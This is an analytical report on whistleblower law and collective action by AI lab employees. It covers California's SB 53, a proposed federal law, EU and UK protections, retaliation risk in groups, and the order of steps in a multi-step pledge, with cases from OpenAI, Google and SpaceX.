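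The penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its reporting duties, but it left the existing penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, about three days' pay for the researcher in the earlier example, who earned $100,000 a month.

The other remedies are stronger. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. That could spare an employee the years the software engineers in Vermont spent waiting for a final result.

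### Arguments over these limits

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025, days before passing it. San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, asked Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, to explain the changes. He said he couldn't recall the details, and his office later said it could not name the people and organisations involved.

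Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result. He said that if too many people had these protections, some would use them unfairly, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. LawAI concedes that limiting reports of catastrophic danger to people who work on it may also make the reports better informed.

Gandhi's argument is much stronger against protecting public posts than against letting more people write to the Attorney General, who can keep their reports confidential. A contractor who tests models for a lab may understand their dangers better than most of the lab's employees do, and a confidential report from the contractor would reveal no more to rivals than the same report from an employee.

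Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk would cause. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes a similar objection, and also criticises the law for not specifying back pay or damages and for letting labs force disputes into private arbitration. New York's whistleblower law has no such threshold, and covers an employee who reasonably believes her employer's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

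SB 53 protects reports made before harm occurs, since it covers "foreseeable" risks, which haven't yet come about. A San Francisco Public Press comparison of several laws wrongly says it doesn't, probably because the definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that harm has already happened. But that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

Ganz and Koch object in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law leaves individual employees to reveal specific dangers when it could have required the companies to do so. They also cite a survey in which no lab employee who responded felt confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The Attorney General's office has since announced plans to hire an AI expert. The expert may still be unable to do much about a dangerous model that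 breaks no law, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, as LawAI notes.

### One disclosure to four recipients

Suppose Nora tests models for a large San Francisco lab. She finds that a new model gives expert-level help in making a virus deadlier, and she reasonably believes it could help someone kill thousands. The lab releases the model anyway and states in a published report that it found no such ability in testing. Nora can therefore report both a catastrophic danger and a false statement that may break the law.

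She begins by telling her manager. SB 53 protects her because a covered employee may report either problem to someone with authority over her. Telling the manager also doesn't break her confidentiality agreement, assuming the manager is allowed to see the results. A colleague in sales who learned of the tests would be protected for reporting the false statement to his own manager, but not for reporting the danger alone.

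The manager does nothing, so Nora writes to the Attorney General and attaches a two-page summary of the results. SB 53 again protects her, and the lab can't use her contract to stop her. Because she suspects lawbreaking and reports it in confidence, she also has the federal immunity from trade secret claims. If the lab had published nothing false and Nora reported only the danger, SB 53 would still protect her from retaliation, but the federal immunity might not apply. She should therefore state the suspected violation clearly. She would also be wise not to download thousands of unrelated files as evidence.

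Nora then considers sending the summary to an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests the lab's models. If the lab has authorised her to share these results, she is doing her job. If it hasn't, she breaches her contract, and neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity protects her, because the evaluator is neither a government official nor her lawyer. Whether the lab gave permission can be disputed, as happened with OpenAI staff's contact with METR. The evaluator may also be unable to act on the summary, because its own agreement with the lab can forbid disclosure. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut protections for evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute.

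Finally she gives the summary to a newspaper. SB 53 doesn't protect this disclosure, even though she told her manager and the Attorney General first. The lab could dismiss her for the leak and sue her for breach of contract, and perhaps for revealing a trade secret. It still couldn't lawfully dismiss her for her earlier reports, but the leak would make it much easier to give a different reason for dismissing her.

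Nora would still have some arguments. Gantt suggests in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious risk might win a claim that the dismissal violated public policy. Another California statute stops employers from making staff sign away their right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, and it doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure. But it mainly concerns harassment and discrimination, so a court might not apply it to a misleading safety report. No known ruling addresses either argument in a case like hers. Section 7 would help only if the disclosure concerned her working conditions.

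If she told the newspaper only that the lab's report was misleading, without giving any results, she would reveal less, but she would still be relying on confidential knowledge.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill had six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, and a matching bill followed in the House of Representatives. LawAI traces the idea partly to anger over OpenAI's exit paperwork.

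As far as is known, the proposal hasn't become law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The paper calls this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes that bill every year. There are no known reports of a vote since.

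The bill would cover all current and former employees and contractors. They could report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. Protected reports would include those made to managers, regulators, the US Attorney General and members of Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and twice her lost pay. Employment contracts couldn't force employees to take these cases to arbitration.

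Doubling could matter a great deal if a court counts lost shares. The researcher in the earlier labour-law example had lost $3.7 million after four years, almost all of it in shares, and doubling would make that $7.4 million. If the court counted only the $100,000 in salary she lost during her four months without a job, she would receive $200,000. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the bill mention equity explicitly because the case law is unsettled.

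They also criticise the words "failure to appropriately respond". A lab could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee's report wasn't protected. In Nora's case, it might say that it had added a warning label to the model.

The bill wouldn't protect Nora's disclosure to the newspaper. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting public disclosure when earlier reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They also want to protect outside evaluators whom a lab has given access, and to stop employers from using an employee's visa to retaliate.

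A rival proposal could weaken California's existing protections. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has whistleblower protections with similar remedies, but it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It also refers to the disclosures federal employees may make, which include dangers to public safety, so a court would have to decide whether lab staff could rely on that reference to report such dangers.

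The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. That might cancel many of SB 53's duties on labs, and with them much of what California employees can report. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks this part makes it harmful overall. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already argued that Congress should never trade away state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection.

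### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which would matter to couples who both work in AI. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may report it inside the company or go straight to an authority.

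The directive protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if she reasonably fears that the authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

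If she meets these conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, the company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. She would find it harder to show that she needed to publish a virus recipe than to show that she needed to reveal that the lab had hidden a test result.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A report must still concern a breach, not just a danger, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, so a lab that ignores such a risk is probably breaking the law. The European Commission's AI Office has its own channel for whistleblowers, and the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

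If Nora worked in Dublin, she could write to the AI Office and, if it did nothing for three months, give the newspaper the information it needed to expose the breach. If the danger was imminent, she might not have to wait. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so although a researcher in San Francisco can also send the AI Office a report, she would depend on American law if her lab dismissed her for it.

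### The United Kingdom

Since 1998, British law has been able to protect workers who disclose a danger even when no rule has been broken. They must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to the health or safety of even one person.

British law protects workers most readily when they tell their employer or a lawyer. It also protects them when they tell an official on a government list, if the subject is within that official's remit and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so a DeepMind researcher might have to decide whether her concern belongs with the health and safety regulator, the data protection regulator or someone else.

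The law protects disclosure to a newspaper under stricter conditions. The worker must not act for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions: she has told her employer or a listed official, she reasonably fears retaliation for telling them, or she has no listed official to tell and believes her employer would destroy the evidence. If the problem is exceptionally serious, she doesn't have to meet any of these three. If Nora worked in London and had already told her manager, she would have a good case, particularly if she kept the recipe out of the newspaper.

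An employee with a more speculative fear might struggle to qualify for protection. In a 2004 case about whether a company was likely to break its legal obligations, a British appeal tribunal held that "likely" meant more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that test to future danger, someone who saw a 10% chance of catastrophe could be left unprotected. She would do better to argue that the lab's present work is already endangering people.

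No contract can override these rights, and workers have them from their first day in the job. Compensation for a whistleblower's dismissal has no upper limit, and an employee can ask a tribunal within seven days of her dismissal to keep her pay going until the hearing.

### When several employees make the same disclosure

Under these laws, an unprotected disclosure doesn't become lawful when hundreds of people join in. If 300 employees post confidential test results online, each must show that the law protects that post. Among the signatories of a public letter, someone who learned the facts from a colleague may also have weaker grounds for her belief than the person who ran the test.

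US securities law is unusual in mentioning groups in its definition of a whistleblower, which includes "2 or more individuals acting jointly" who give information to the SEC. If the penalties exceed $1 million, they can share an award of 10% to 30% of the money collected. The percentage doesn't rise with the size of the group. Ten employees who together helped the SEC collect $10 million would share between $1 million and $3 million.

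California's Supreme Court has also made joint reporting easier. In *Kolla's* (2023), a case about a bartender who complained of unpaid wages, it ruled that the state's general whistleblower law can protect an employee even if the person she tells already knows about the violation. If ten employees reported the same false safety statement, a lab therefore couldn't argue that only the first had disclosed it.

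Organising the report can be riskier than sending it. SB 53 protects a covered employee who shares evidence of danger with a colleague only if that colleague is also covered and has authority to investigate or correct the problem, so Nora could lose her protection by circulating test results to find people willing to sign. The EU directive protects "facilitators", who help someone report in a work-related context. The federal bill doesn't explicitly protect employees who help a colleague make a disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add that protection.

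Signatories could avoid much of the risk by sharing one lawyer. Each employee would tell the lawyer only what he or she already knows, and the lawyer would combine the accounts into one confidential report to the Attorney General. The federal immunity covers disclosure to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting suspected lawbreaking, and nobody would need to show confidential documents to other signatories.

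## When numbers protect against retaliation

Labour and whistleblower laws leave large gaps in protection, and an employee who wins a case may wait years for the result. Many signatories will therefore rely on being too numerous to dismiss. How well this protects them depends on how many people the lab is willing to lose and how it chooses whom to dismiss.

### A lab that will dismiss only a few

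With each dismissal the lab loses that person's work, and the loss usually grows with every further dismissal, because fewer colleagues are left to cover the work and they get angrier. Suppose the first dismissal after a protest costs a lab $200,000, and each further one costs $200,000 more than the last. Managers think each dismissal is worth $1.1 million because it discourages future protests. They go ahead with the fifth, which costs $1 million, but not the sixth, which would cost $1.2 million. They therefore dismiss five people, however many took part.

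If a lab dismisses *k* of *n* participants, the average risk of dismissal is *k*/*n*. If it dismisses five, the risk is 100% in a group of 5, 10% in a group of 50 and 1% in a group of 500. The researcher in the earlier example would lose $1,000,000 if the lab dismissed her for refusing a project. At the average risk, her expected loss is $1,000,000 in the group of 5, $100,000 in the group of 50 and $10,000 in the group of 500.

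That assumes managers choose at random, and they have good reasons not to. Dismissing an organiser may prevent the next protest, and dismissing someone who is easy to replace costs the lab less. Suppose each group has four organisers, and another fifth of its members are easy to replace. In the larger groups, the lab dismisses three organisers and two of the easily replaced staff:

| Participants | Average risk | Each organiser | Each easily replaced employee | Everyone else |
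|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 50 | 10% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| 500 | 1% | 75% | 2% | 0% |

If the group grows from 50 people to 500, the easily replaced staff face a tenth of the risk, but the organisers are no safer. The organisers would be safer if more people shared the organising. With 40 organisers, each would face a risk of 3 in 40, or 7.5%. Organisers from outside the company would be safer still, since the lab can't dismiss them.

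Something close to this happened at SpaceX in June 2022, when employees circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. More than 400 people reportedly signed. Over the following weeks, SpaceX dismissed nine employees, equal to about 2% of the signatories. Most of the nine had helped to write or circulate the letter, so the risk fell mainly on the organisers. The NLRB's lawyers brought a case for eight of them in January 2024. The NLRB dropped it in 2026, after another federal agency concluded that SpaceX came under a separate labour law for railways and airlines.

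### When the lab will dismiss more people from a larger group

Managers stopped at five dismissals because each one cost the lab more than the last. If plenty of qualified people want the jobs, every dismissal might cost the lab only $300,000. Since each one is worth $1.1 million to managers, they would then dismiss all 500 participants, and the size of the group would give no protection.

A larger protest also gives managers more reason to break it. If 500 people take part, managers might value each dismissal at $2.1 million and dismiss ten people. The average risk is then 2%, twice what it would have been with a fixed limit but still far below the 10% that a group of 50 faced.

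The best-known case of an employer accepting the full disruption of a mass dismissal is the American air traffic controllers' strike of August 1981. Nearly 13,000 controllers walked out, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who hadn't. Controllers take years to train, but supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept a reduced number of flights going. The strikers had assumed the government couldn't manage without them. A lab's researchers could make the same mistake, particularly if AI can cover more of their work than they realise.

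The limit also applies only to punishments that also hurt the lab. Managers can cut bonuses or deny promotions for 500 people without immediately losing anyone's labour, though some may then leave.

### After attention fades

Dismissing participants gets easier with time. Journalists turn to other stories, replacements learn the work, and a manager who wants to remove someone can find a reason in the next performance review. If a lab dismisses five of 500 participants in the first month and one more in each of the next eleven, it will have dismissed 16, or 3.2%, by the end of the year, and few outsiders will have noticed any one of the later dismissals. Employees dismissed later will also find it harder to prove retaliation, because courts often treat a short gap between a protest and a dismissal as evidence of the motive.

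About 20,000 Google employees walked out on 1 November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. There are no known reports that Google dismissed anyone simply for walking out. But in April 2019 two organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues that managers had retaliated against them. Stapleton said she learned two months after the walkout that she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. She said the company reversed this, at least on paper, after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker said managers had told her to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against either woman, and both had left by the end of July.

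Ordinary reorganisations may explain what happened to the two women, as Google maintained. But organisers can't assume that a quiet first month means the risk is over. The protection lasts only as long as managers believe colleagues would act again if someone were dismissed.

### How much numbers help with each action

Before a mass resignation takes effect, numbers can protect signatories well against dismissal. OpenAI's directors could hardly have dismissed the 97% of staff who signed the letter of November 2023. After signatories leave, a lab can still hurt them in other ways. A private lab, for example, can decide who may take part in a share sale. OpenAI let former employees sell less than current staff in such sales until it changed its rules in 2024.

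Bad references are a smaller worry than rejection by future employers, since many large companies confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment. An employer can reject five known protesters and lose little, but would give up much of the available talent by rejecting 500 experienced researchers. Large numbers help much less if the signatories have promised to stay out of capability work.

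Employers could also agree not to hire anyone who quit, though this would probably break antitrust law. In a loosely similar case in the 2000s, several Silicon Valley companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over it.

Employees who refuse work can't stay anonymous, because each has to turn down an assignment. Managers therefore know everyone who has refused and how hard each person is to replace. In the earlier example, five refusals were enough to stop a large training run. The lab needs one of those five to change their mind, so it has a strong reason not to dismiss them until it has trained someone else. But if 150 of the 200 people who could check training data refuse, the lab can dismiss any of those 150 without delaying that project. The five are therefore safer than the 150, at least for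 the first few months.

Joint disclosure protects people best when they publish only an opinion. Everyone signs the same text, so no signatory has said anything worse than the others, and some can withhold their names. The people who drafted the letter are still exposed to retaliation, as they were at SpaceX.

If the letter contains confidential facts, the lab can look for whoever supplied them. Suppose 500 people sign a letter that quotes an unpublished test result, and the lab can see from its records that only six of them had opened the file. The investigation would start with those six, and the other 494 signatures would barely protect them. A lab can also give each reader of a document a slightly different version, so that a quotation identifies its source. Removing names from the letter does not protect anyone against either method.

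### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on its safety team. OpenAI had allowed two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

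OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini but gave no public details of what any of the three researchers had done.

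The three described quite different conversations. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The company said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow what they are doing and why. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni had discussed this work with board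 members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

Wang's case involved access to an executive's inbox, which she had received for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't do so. The letter says that the executive's emails appeared mixed in with her own, that she opened a sensitive one by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes.

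The two sides disagree less about METR than it first appears. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. That makes Korbak's account of what he heard plausible. The letter says that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, but that the company was still developing them during the investigation. Outsiders can't tell from what either side has published whether he broke a rule.

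The three sent the letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and published it on 8 October. They denied leaking information about the design of the company's Astra model to a news site, and said they were never given a chance to answer a rumour about a board-level memo. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict METR's access. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and write clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

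OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader told staff the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The three worried most about the colleagues they had left behind. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month could now lead to dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess where the limit was. Wang warned staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. The main evidence that staff are afraid comes from the three, who have an obvious interest in the dispute but also know the people concerned. If they are right, a lab can silence far more people than it dismisses, especially when it doesn't explain what the dismissed employees did. Employees who don't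 know the rule can't be sure they are keeping to it, so they may stop talking to outsiders altogether.

Wang called on employees to take a stand. There are no known reports that employees have threatened to quit or refused work in response, or that any of the three researchers has sued. Employees responded very differently to Altman's dismissal in 2023, but the three researchers are less important to the company's survival than its chief executive, and their colleagues had no share sale that depended on their return.

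The dismissals are an imperfect test of group protection because the three had not joined one protest together, but they do show that it doesn't extend to accusations about individual conduct. There are no known reports that OpenAI punished anyone for signing "Pacing the Frontier". According to the letter, Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular, but that did not protect her against a complaint about an inbox. If OpenAI's account is true, it would have dismissed the three however many colleagues agreed with them. If the three's account is true, the company used individual conduct as a pretext, and a lab could do the same to the organisers of a pledge. Either way, organisers have good reason to follow the rules on files, email and outside contacts strictly, and to get permissions in writing.

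### Google and Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. On 16 April 2024, Google employees who opposed it occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the Sunnyvale office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud division. The protest lasted about ten hours, until police arrested nine people who had refused to leave.

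Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. It kept investigating and dismissed more the following week, bringing the total to about 50. The company said some had taken longer to identify because they had worn masks and no badges. It insisted that everyone it dismissed had personally taken part in disruption inside its buildings. The organisers, a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, said Google had also dismissed bystanders.

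So Google seems to have tried to dismiss everyone it could identify as a participant, and *k* was close to *n*. Fifty people were less than 0.03% of the roughly 180,000 employees of Google's parent company, and they did not all work on one project that would stop without them. The dismissals brought Google some bad publicity but disrupted very little work. On 18 April, the day after the first 28 dismissals, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

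At the end of April 2024, the dismissed workers complained to the NLRB, arguing that they had engaged in protected concerted activity and asking for their jobs back with lost pay. There are no known reports that the board ruled in their favour or that Google has rehired any of them. Their case had two difficulties that a well-drafted pledge could avoid. First, they protested mainly about how a customer would use Google's products, although they also raised the working conditions of staff who objected. Second, occupying an executive's office gave Google a reason to dismiss them that didn't depend on their opinions.

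That second difficulty makes it hard to say how much the small number mattered. Google is not known to have dismissed any of the thousands of employees who signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven, but signing a petition is much milder than a sit-in, and engineers were harder to replace in 2018. If 5,000 people had occupied the offices, Google could not have dismissed them all as easily, though it could still have singled out the fifty who organised it.

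### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Many surveys have measured retaliation against individuals, and their results vary widely. More than 40,000 federal employees answered a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board. Among those who had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing, about a third said they had experienced a threat or act of reprisal. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit that surveys employees at American companies, found that 21% of people who had reported misconduct in 2013 said they suffered retaliation, rising to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is very unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so changes in the survey probably explain part of the rise. The surveys also count slights, such as a manager ignoring someone, and not only serious acts such as dismissal.

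*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that 82% of the named employees who had exposed a fraud were dismissed, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That figure is based on a few dozen people at most, all of whom had revealed something serious enough to make the news.

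A researcher who raises a concern with her manager is more like the people in the surveys, while one who gives a newspaper evidence of a cover-up is more like those in the fraud study. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) found a compatible pattern in 26 earlier samples totalling 18,781 people. Whistleblowers reported more retaliation if they had gone outside the organisation and less if their supervisors supported them.

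None of these studies shows whether acting in a group lowers the risk. The closest evidence comes from American union campaigns, in which large numbers of employees act together and some employers dismiss people for it. John Schmitt and Ben Zipperer (2007), in *Dropping the Ax*, used NLRB records to estimate how many union supporters employers had illegally dismissed during election campaigns. By the middle of the 2000s, the average supporter ran a risk of about 1.8%. If employers dismissed only activists, and activists made up a tenth of supporters, each activist's risk would be

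1.8% ÷ 0.10 = 18%,

or almost one in five. The tenth is an assumption, and the records miss people who never filed a charge. But the estimate shows how a small average risk can conceal a large one for organisers, as in the *k*/*n* example.

*Unlawful* (Celine McNicholas and colleagues, 2019) examined charges filed against employers around union elections held in 2016 and 2017. Workers or unions accused employers of breaking the law in 41.5% of the elections, and of illegally dismissing someone in about a fifth. Accusations of any kind rose to about 54% in workplaces where more than 60 people could vote. A larger group may therefore be more likely to see at least one person punished, even if each member is safer. For example, if the chance of one dismissal rose from 20% in a group of 20 to 40% in a group of 200, each member's average risk of dismissal would still fall from 1% to 0.2%.

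There is little evidence on whether acting as a group protects whistleblowers from retaliation. No known study compares lone whistleblowers with groups who made similar complaints to similar employers, and none covers AI labs. Such a study would also be hard to interpret, because people may be more likely to act together when the wrongdoing is obvious or when they expect their employer to be lenient. Either could make groups look safer than they are. Groups may also never form where people fear retaliation most, so researchers would have no record of those cases.

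## Combining the actions in one pledge, and in what order

A pledge can call for more than one action. Signatories might speak out first, refuse work if that fails, and quit if the refusal fails too. They need to plan the order, because each action changes what they can do next.

People who quit have no work left to refuse. They can still speak, but they need to do it soon, because an engineer's warning about an unreleased model can't wait as long as a general's opinion of a president. Adelman, in *Listen Closely*, recalls that James Mattis, a retired general, resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 and didn't publicly criticise President Trump until June 2020.

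Speaking out can get someone dismissed before a refusal begins, especially if the statement contains confidential facts. In the earlier example of a large training run, the lab needed five months to train replacements for its specialists. If it dismisses a specialist in January, it loses her work on a June run, just as it would if she refused to work on it, but it has time to train a replacement.

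A refusal can also lead to resignations, because people who would never have quit over a training run might quit if the lab fired a friend for refusing to work on it.

### Working backwards from the last step

Signatories can plan the sequence by starting with its last step. The lab in the earlier example would lose 300 researcher-months if 100 people quit, and 100 if it met their demand. Suppose the same people would first publish a statement, and the lab would lose recruits and customers worth 10 researcher-months. They would then refuse to work on one project, for a loss of 60. Managers are sure people would take these two steps but think there is only a 20% chance that they would quit.

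Once quitting is the only action left, the lab's expected loss from holding out is 20% × 300 = 60, compared with 100 from conceding, so it holds out.

Before the refusal, a lab that holds out loses 60 to the refusal and another 60, on average, to the possible walkout. That total of 120 is more than the 100 it would lose by conceding, so it does better to concede. Before the statement, managers can foresee that they would concede at the next step anyway. If they wait, they lose 10 to the statement and then 100 by conceding, for a total of 110, so they do best to concede immediately.

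The refusal and the threat to quit each have an expected cost of only 60, so neither would be enough alone. Together they would be enough, but only until the refusal ends. Signatories should therefore announce the whole sequence at the start and do most of their negotiating before the refusal begins.

Carrying out one step can also make the next more believable. Suppose managers aren't sure about the refusal either. They think a group that would quit always refuses first, while a bluffing group refuses a quarter of the time. Out of 100 such groups, all 20 serious ones refuse and so do 20 of the 80 bluffing ones, so half of the groups that refuse are serious. After a refusal, managers should raise their estimate of the chance of a walkout to 50% and its expected cost to 150, and they should now concede.

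A step that involves no risk or sacrifice, such as signing a letter that the chief executive has already signed, can't persuade managers in this way, because people who were bluffing would take it too.

### When this order fails

Announcing the steps gives the lab time to prepare. If it trains replacements during the weeks after the statement, it might lose only 10 from the refusal. By holding out, it would then lose 10 + 60 = 70 from the refusal onward, or 80 from the statement onward. Both are less than 100, so the lab can hold out through the whole sequence. A small group that depends on surprise would do better to hand over its work safely, start refusing without warning and publish its reasons the same day.

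The sequence also takes time. It lasts 74 days if signatories allow 14 days for a reply to the statement, 30 days for the refusal and 30 days' notice before quitting. A lab that plans to release a dangerous model in 10 days will have released it before anyone refuses to work on it.

In that case, the people preparing the release should refuse immediately, while colleagues who know of the danger report it to the authorities. Quitting would add little, because the effects of losing staff build up over months, and those who quit could no longer look for faults in the model. A pledge with several steps therefore needs an exception that lets signatories go straight to refusal when the timetable is too slow.

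Speaking out first, then refusing the work, then quitting works best when the dispute will last for months and the lab can't easily reassign the work, even with warning.

### Exit, voice and resignation in protest

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

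One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which gave poor service even though its customers could send their goods by lorry. The most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of fighting for a better railway. Managers could rely on public money to cover the losses, so they felt little pressure to improve.

In a later essay, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, except from people who felt loyal, while voice did. But lab employees usually give up far more by quitting than by signing a statement, so they have another reason to speak before they leave.

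Hirschman also explained why officials who disagree with a policy keep putting off their resignation. According to City Ethics, he observed that these officials feel more indispensable as things get worse. He warned about the "official dissenter", whose job is to disagree in private and who gives up the threat to resign in protest. A lab could put a pledge's leaders in this role by offering them seats on a safety committee. Before any such offer arrives, signatories can protect themselves by setting a date for the pledge's last step.

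For their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior US officials who had resigned between 1900 and 1970, and found that fewer than one in ten had protested publicly. They argued that American officials put loyalty to the team above conscience because speaking out could end a political career. A British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, and so can still speak there and has a chance of returning to office.

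Lab employees who quit might stay quiet for similar reasons, so a pledge to quit should include the statement they will publish when they go. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare possible actions. They thought quitting in protest was much more effective than quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier. They thought quitting in general was riskier and had less impact than leaking and other ways of spreading information. Only five people completed the full set of comparisons, so these ratings are little more than informed opinion.

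Clark (2022) counts more than a hundred principled resignations by federal officials during Trump's first term, and argues that acting together is most powerful when a group of senior officials threatens to resign. In January 2021, for example, leaders of the Justice Department told Trump in private that they would resign if he replaced the acting attorney general with an official who supported his claims of election fraud. He dropped the plan that evening, so they did not have to resign.

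Actual resignations can make an institution worse. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) calls every principled resignation "an adverse selection", though it accepts that resigning can be a useful signal. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) reaches a slightly different result with a mathematical model of the civil service, in which moderates are the most likely to quit, while some people with stronger views stay and wait for the next president.

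Lab employees have less reason to wait than people who work under a president, whose term has an end date. A lab's chief executive may stay for decades, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

### The "Never Again" pledge of 2016

Technology workers have already tried a pledge with several steps. A group of them published the Never Again pledge on 13 December 2016, the day before technology executives met Trump in New York. During his campaign, Trump had spoken of creating a database of Muslims and had promised mass deportations. Fortune (2016) reported that the signatories drew comparisons with the Holocaust and the internment of Japanese Americans.

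They promised not to help create databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. If they found data misuse at their company that they considered illegal or unethical, they would follow these steps, according to the text in The Living Library's *neveragain.tech*:

1. Work with colleagues and managers to correct it.
2. If that failed, speak out publicly and blow the whistle responsibly, without endangering users.
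3. Resign if the company tried to force them to take part and they had no authority to stop it.

The pledge required each person to refuse from the day they signed, no matter how many others joined, so it was not a conditional pledge. It also set no deadlines for moving from one step to the next.

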